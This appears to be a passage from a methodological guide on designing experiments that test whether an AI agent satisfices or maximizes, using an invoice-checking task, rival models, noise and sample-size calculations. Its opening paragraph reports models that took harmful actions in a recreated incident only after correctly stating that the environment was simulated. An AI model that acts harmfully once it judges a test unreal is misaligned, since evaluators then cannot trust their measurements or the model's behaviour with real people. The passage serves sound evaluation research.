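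Most tests are simulated, however, so an agent that doubts an invented cost may be right. Anthropic had this problem when it recreated one of the incidents for newer models. The models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to real situations.

A tester can reduce the problem by using a cost that matters within the test. For example, an agent could receive 100 attempts to divide among ten tasks. If it uses 60 on the first, it has only 40 left for the other nine, even if the customers are fictional. This makes the agent's use of attempts easier to interpret, but the tester still learns little about whether the agent would avoid harming a real customer.

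## Combine the tests in one experiment

In each test so far, some maximizers look like satisficers, or some satisficers look like maximizers. A tester who runs all the tests on the same agent and task can use one test to resolve an ambiguity left by another.

The invoice task works well for this. After processing a batch, the agent can buy up to 60 rounds of checking. Each round costs 0.1 units and removes about 10 percent of the remaining errors. This gives the usual curve, p = 1 − e^(−c), where p is the share of invoices the agent gets right and c is the total it spends on checking.

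### Settle the cost and the rival models first

The tester first chooses a cost that matters within the test, such as money the agent also needs for later batches, and states it in the prompt. Before looking at any choices, the tester should check that the agent understands the payoffs. In Malenfant's game, all five models identified the higher-paying action at least 99.7 percent of the time. Fable 5 was right every time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why it queried even when querying paid less. It is harder to check whether the agent believes the cost is real, but the tester can strengthen the evidence for it in some runs and see whether the choices change.

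The tester should also write down the rival models before collecting data, since a comparison can only find the best of the models in it. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, ran five versions of a two-player game to compare three accounts of how people play. The best of the three overall was that players reason their way to an equilibrium. The researchers then added a fourth account, that players tend to repeat whatever has paid off before, and it beat the other three in all five versions.

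Leaving out a rival explanation can also exaggerate the evidence for satisficing. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* describes animals that added items to a sack with a limited capacity. The researchers estimated the total reward that satisfied each animal and measured how well this threshold explained when the animal stopped adding items. They warn that this measure may be too high because the animals also stopped to avoid breaking the sack.

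For the invoice task, six rivals cover the main possibilities:

- The smooth maximizer values every percentage point of accuracy at 0.2 units.
- The kinked maximizer values a point at 0.3 units up to 95 percent and 0.1 beyond it.
- The capped maximizer values a point at 0.3 units up to 95 percent and gives no credit beyond it.
- The fixed satisficer stops at 95 percent accuracy. It is also content with a 95 percent chance that the finished batch reaches the client.
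- The adapting satisficer starts with the same levels. After each batch, it moves its accuracy level halfway toward the one the smooth maximizer would choose.
- The deadline follower stops when it has used half the rounds it is allowed to buy.

At stakes of 20 and a difficulty of 1, all six models buy about 30 rounds and reach 95 percent. A seventh model that answers at random is worth adding to catch an agent that isn't engaging with the task.

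### What each rival predicts

The table shows what happens when the tester changes one thing at a time. Where the adapting satisficer has two figures, they are for the first and second batches after the change. The delivery offer costs nothing and raises the chance that the finished batch reaches the client.

| Model | Stakes × 4 | Difficulty × 2 | Round limit × 2 | Free rise in accuracy, 95 to 99% | Free rise in delivery chance, 96 to 99.9% |
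|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximizer | 98.8% | 90% | 95% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Kinked maximizer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 95% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Capped maximizer | 95% | 93.3% | 95% | Indifferent | Accepts |
| Fixed satisficer | 95% | 95% | 95% | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Adapting satisficer | 95%, then 96.9% | 95%, then 92.5% | 95% | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Deadline follower | 95% | 78% | 99.8% | No prediction | No prediction |
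| Pairs left unresolved | Capped–fixed, capped–deadline, fixed–deadline | Kinked–capped | All pairs without the deadline follower | Smooth–kinked, capped–fixed, capped–adapting, fixed–adapting, all pairs with the deadline follower | Smooth–kinked, smooth–capped, kinked–capped, fixed–adapting, all pairs with the deadline follower |

The stakes and difficulty tests are enough to separate all six if the tester watches at least two batches after each change and knows how much each maximizer values a point. For example, if the capped maximizer values each point below 95 percent at 1 unit instead of 0.3, it stays at 95 percent when the difficulty doubles, as the fixed satisficer does. Only the delivery offer then distinguishes them.

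Like the fixed satisficer, a kinked maximizer that values each percentage point below 95 percent at 1 unit and each point above it at 0.01 units stays at 95 percent in the first three tests, but both free offers separate the two. The free offers are just as important if the adapting satisficer, like the smooth maximizer, adjusts as soon as it reads the new stakes and difficulty in the prompt.

### What choice noise hides

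Real agents don't follow any of these rules perfectly. A common way to model a noisy maximizer is to make its probability of accepting an offer rise smoothly with the offer's net value:

P(accept) = σ(β(V·Δp − λ·c)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The *precision* β measures how closely the agent's choices follow the values in the model. At β = 0, the agent accepts half of all offers, whatever they are. At a very high β, it almost always follows the acceptance rule.

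Multiplying out the brackets gives βV·Δp − βλ·c, so we can estimate βV and βλ from choices, but not β, V and λ separately. An agent with β = 1, V = 40 and λ = 2 accepts each offer with the same probability as one with β = 2, V = 20 and λ = 1. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the general result that choice probabilities stay the same if we multiply the precision by any positive constant and divide the utilities by the same constant.

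The ratio of βV to βλ is still V/λ, the stakes R. Economists deal with the missing scale by fixing one quantity in advance. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes two ways to do this, which are to fix the variance of the noise or to fix the weight on one observed variable. Setting λ = 1 uses the second method and expresses everything in units of cost:

P(accept) = σ(β(R·Δp − c))

The agent's indifference point is now c = R·Δp, which doesn't depend on β. The table shows how often three agents accept a gain of five percentage points.

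| Price | R = 20, β = 2 | R = 20, β = 6 | R = 40, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 5% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.2% | 50% |

Raising β makes the response steeper but leaves the indifference point at a price of 1, while doubling the stakes moves it to 2. At a price of 0.5, the two changes have the same effect, so a tester who used only that price could mistake a more consistent agent for one that cares more about success.

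A steep response isn't a sign of stronger maximizing either, because a satisficer that rarely makes mistakes switches just as abruptly from accepting to refusing when it reaches its aspiration level. With a language model, the user can also change the precision through the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) estimated that GPT-4o's precision in choices between gambles fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5.

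If a model answers "accept" or "refuse" immediately, the tester may not need to estimate its acceptance rate from repeated choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a single pass through the model yields the scores that determine each token's probability. The difference between the scores for the two answers corresponds to β(V·Δp − λ·c), so the tester can observe this quantity directly. This saves trials but doesn't separate β from V and λ. It also works less well when the model reasons first, because the scores then depend on the particular reasoning it wrote.

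An agent may also favor one answer regardless of the offer. If a bias toward "accept" adds 0.4 inside σ, the indifference point rises by 0.4/β, which is 0.2 units at β = 2 and 0.1 at β = 4, so a change in precision moves the indifference point. The tester can counter this by swapping the labels and order of the answers in half the trials, and by including the bias in the fitted model. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, simulated learners with a bias toward one side and found that including the bias in the fitted model made the estimates of the other parameters much more accurate.

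### How many trials are enough

The number of trials depends mostly on how often the agent departs from its rule. Suppose the agent has reached 95 percent accuracy, and the tester offers one more percentage point for 0.3 units. At stakes of 20, the smooth maximizer will give up at most 0.2 units for that point, so it refuses. At stakes of 40, it will give up as much as 0.4, so it accepts. The fixed satisficer refuses at both stakes.

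If each agent breaks its rule in 10 percent of trials, the maximizer accepts at the higher stakes with probability 0.9 and the satisficer with probability 0.1. An acceptance is therefore nine times as likely from the maximizer, and a refusal nine times as likely from the satisficer. Three independent trials with the same result give a likelihood ratio of 9³, or 729 to 1.

All three trials will agree with the agent's rule about 73 percent of the time. If one disagrees, the ratio is only 9 to 1, and the tester should continue. A simple plan is to add trials until the ratio reaches 100 to 1 in either direction. If one of the two models is correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 to 1 in favor of the other is at most 1 percent.

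With 40 percent errors, each trial favors one model by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and many trials favor the wrong one. The average gain in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

0.6·ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081

Since ln 100 = 4.605, it takes about 4.605/0.081 = 57 trials on average to reach 100 to 1. A tester who fixes the number of trials at 57 in advance has about an even chance of reaching that ratio, and needs about 125 trials for a 90 percent chance.

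A larger offer can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. At stakes of 40, one point for 0.3 units gives the maximizer a surplus of only 0.1, and an error rate of 40 percent corresponds to a β of about 4. Offering four points for 1.2 units keeps the tradeoff rate the same but raises the surplus to 0.4, which lowers the error rate to about 16 percent at the same β. If the satisficer makes errors equally rarely, about four trials are enough on average. The reduction is smaller if the agent's choices become noisier as offers get larger.

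The average gain per trial is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far apart two models' predictions are. Balietti and colleagues used it to choose the most informative version of their game. They also asked experts in economics and related fields to choose a version, and the 55 who completed the survey showed little agreement. The experts' most common choice had the highest payout allowed, while the best version by this measure had the lowest. The experts' choice would therefore have been more expensive to run and less informative.

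The best offer also depends on which agents the tester wants to tell apart. At stakes of 40, the kinked maximizer gives up at most 0.2 units for a point above 95 percent, so both it and the satisficer refuse at 0.3. Three refusals at 0.3 therefore don't favor the satisficer over the kinked maximizer. At 0.1 units, both maximizers accept and the satisficer refuses. The tester needs to make both offers, and to run some trials at stakes of 20 to identify an agent that accepts everything.

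Repeated answers count as separate trials only if they are independent. At a temperature of 0, a model may give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so three identical answers may provide little more evidence than one. Changing the invoices and the wording between trials reduces this problem.

### Rehearse on simulated agents

Before testing the real agent, the tester can simulate choices from each candidate model on the planned trials, fit every model to those choices and count how often the comparison selects the model that generated them. Wilson and Collins call this *model recovery*. In their example, they used each of five learning models to simulate 1,000 choices between two slot machines. When the choices were noisy, the most complex model was selected only 30 percent of the time on data it had generated. With less noise, the models were much easier to tell apart.

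The same simulations show how likely the winning model is to have produced the data. The random-choice model always won on data it had generated, but it also won on noisy data from other models. If the five models were equally likely beforehand, a win for random choice meant only a 54 percent chance that it had produced the data, compared with 97 percent for a win by the most complex model. For the invoice task, the tester should check in particular how often a noisy kinked or capped maximizer is misclassified as a fixed satisficer.

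Rehearsing the experiment can reveal problems that the theory doesn't show. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that a finite experiment may not recover an agent's utility function, even when the agent's full set of choices would determine it. For example, adding gambles with stated odds made the agent's utilities recoverable in principle, but in Helzner's simulations it narrowed the range of uncertainty by less than 1 percent for the same number of choices.

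The tester can also try the analysis on a real language model by telling the model which rule to follow. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told three models how much to value money, equality and the environment, then estimated those values from the models' choices in three games. The estimates distinguished extreme instructions well but intermediate ones poorly. When the intended weights on money were 0.33 and 0.50, the average estimates were 0.47 and 0.48. Telling a model to stop at 95 percent is therefore a useful check on the analysis, but if the result doesn't match the instruction, the model may not have followed it exactly.

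### Run the tests and predict the rest

With the design settled, the tester can run the experiment in this order:

1. Repeat the standard condition, with stakes of 20 and a difficulty of 1, to measure the agent's usual accuracy and its noise.
2. Combine stakes of 10, 20 and 40 with difficulties of 0.5, 1 and 2, so that neither always rises with the other. Announce each change before the first batch and run at least two batches.
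3. Once the agent has stopped, offer more accuracy at several prices per point, including 0.3 and 0.1 units.
4. Double the round limit in some runs and leave everything else the same.
5. Make the free accuracy and delivery offers, with the options in shuffled order.
6. Run a few batches at stakes of 80, and leave these out of the fitting.

The first analysis should plot accuracy and acceptance rates in each condition. Wilson and Collins advise that fitting a model is almost pointless if the expected pattern isn't visible without one.

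Next, the tester fits every rival model to part of the data and compares their predictions for the rest. Comparing them on the data used for fitting would favor the more flexible models. For example, the kinked maximizer becomes the smooth maximizer when its two values are equal, so it can never fit those data worse than the smooth one does. A threshold model can have the same advantage, as the satisficing model of Sandorf and colleagues becomes a maximizing one when no wine can reach its threshold.

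The data used to fit the models must be separate from the data used to test their predictions. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of their 500 scenarios for each game ten times and the other 400 once. The repetitions helped them measure noise, and the single runs covered more situations. They kept all repetitions of a scenario together so that no model was tested on a scenario it had been fitted to.

A harder test is to fit the rival models to one kind of choice and use them to predict another. When Abels and colleagues' models had no instructions about values and chose from simple menus, they gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. An invoice agent's answers to explicit offers may likewise poorly predict how long it keeps checking. To find out, the tester can fit the rival models to those answers and use them to predict how many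 rounds the agent buys.

The model that best predicts an agent's choices may still miss the behavior that matters. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which a model that repeated earlier choices fitted better than one that responded to rewards, although it could never switch when the better option became the worse one. Similarly, if an invoice agent refuses most offers, a model that usually refuses may score well without reproducing a switch at higher stakes. The tester should simulate the best-predicting model and check that its behavior changes between conditions in the same way as the real agent's.

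### What to report

The report should give the model version, effort setting, sampling temperature, round limit and full prompt, since any of these could change the result. It should also state the ranges of stakes, difficulties and prices, because an agent that stayed at 95 percent between stakes of 10 and 80 might not do so at 8,000. It should include error rates and the number of invalid answers, since discarding many answers from one condition could create or hide a difference between conditions.

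If the agent didn't respond to higher stakes, the tester should report the smallest response the experiment could have detected. Helzner found no clear effect of temperature on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision in choices about insurance claims. But the experiment could reliably detect only changes in precision of at least about 36 per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's change on the same task was about 25. Claude could therefore have responded as strongly as GPT-4o without the experiment showing it. An unchanged success level is evidence that the agent isn't a cost-sensitive maximizer only if the experiment could have detected a maximizer's response.

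Finally, the report should list every rejected model, along with how well it predicted the held-out choices and how often it was confused with the selected model in simulations. If the tester compared the fixed satisficer only with the smooth maximizer, the conclusion should name both, so that readers know a capped maximizer wasn't tested and might have predicted the same choices.
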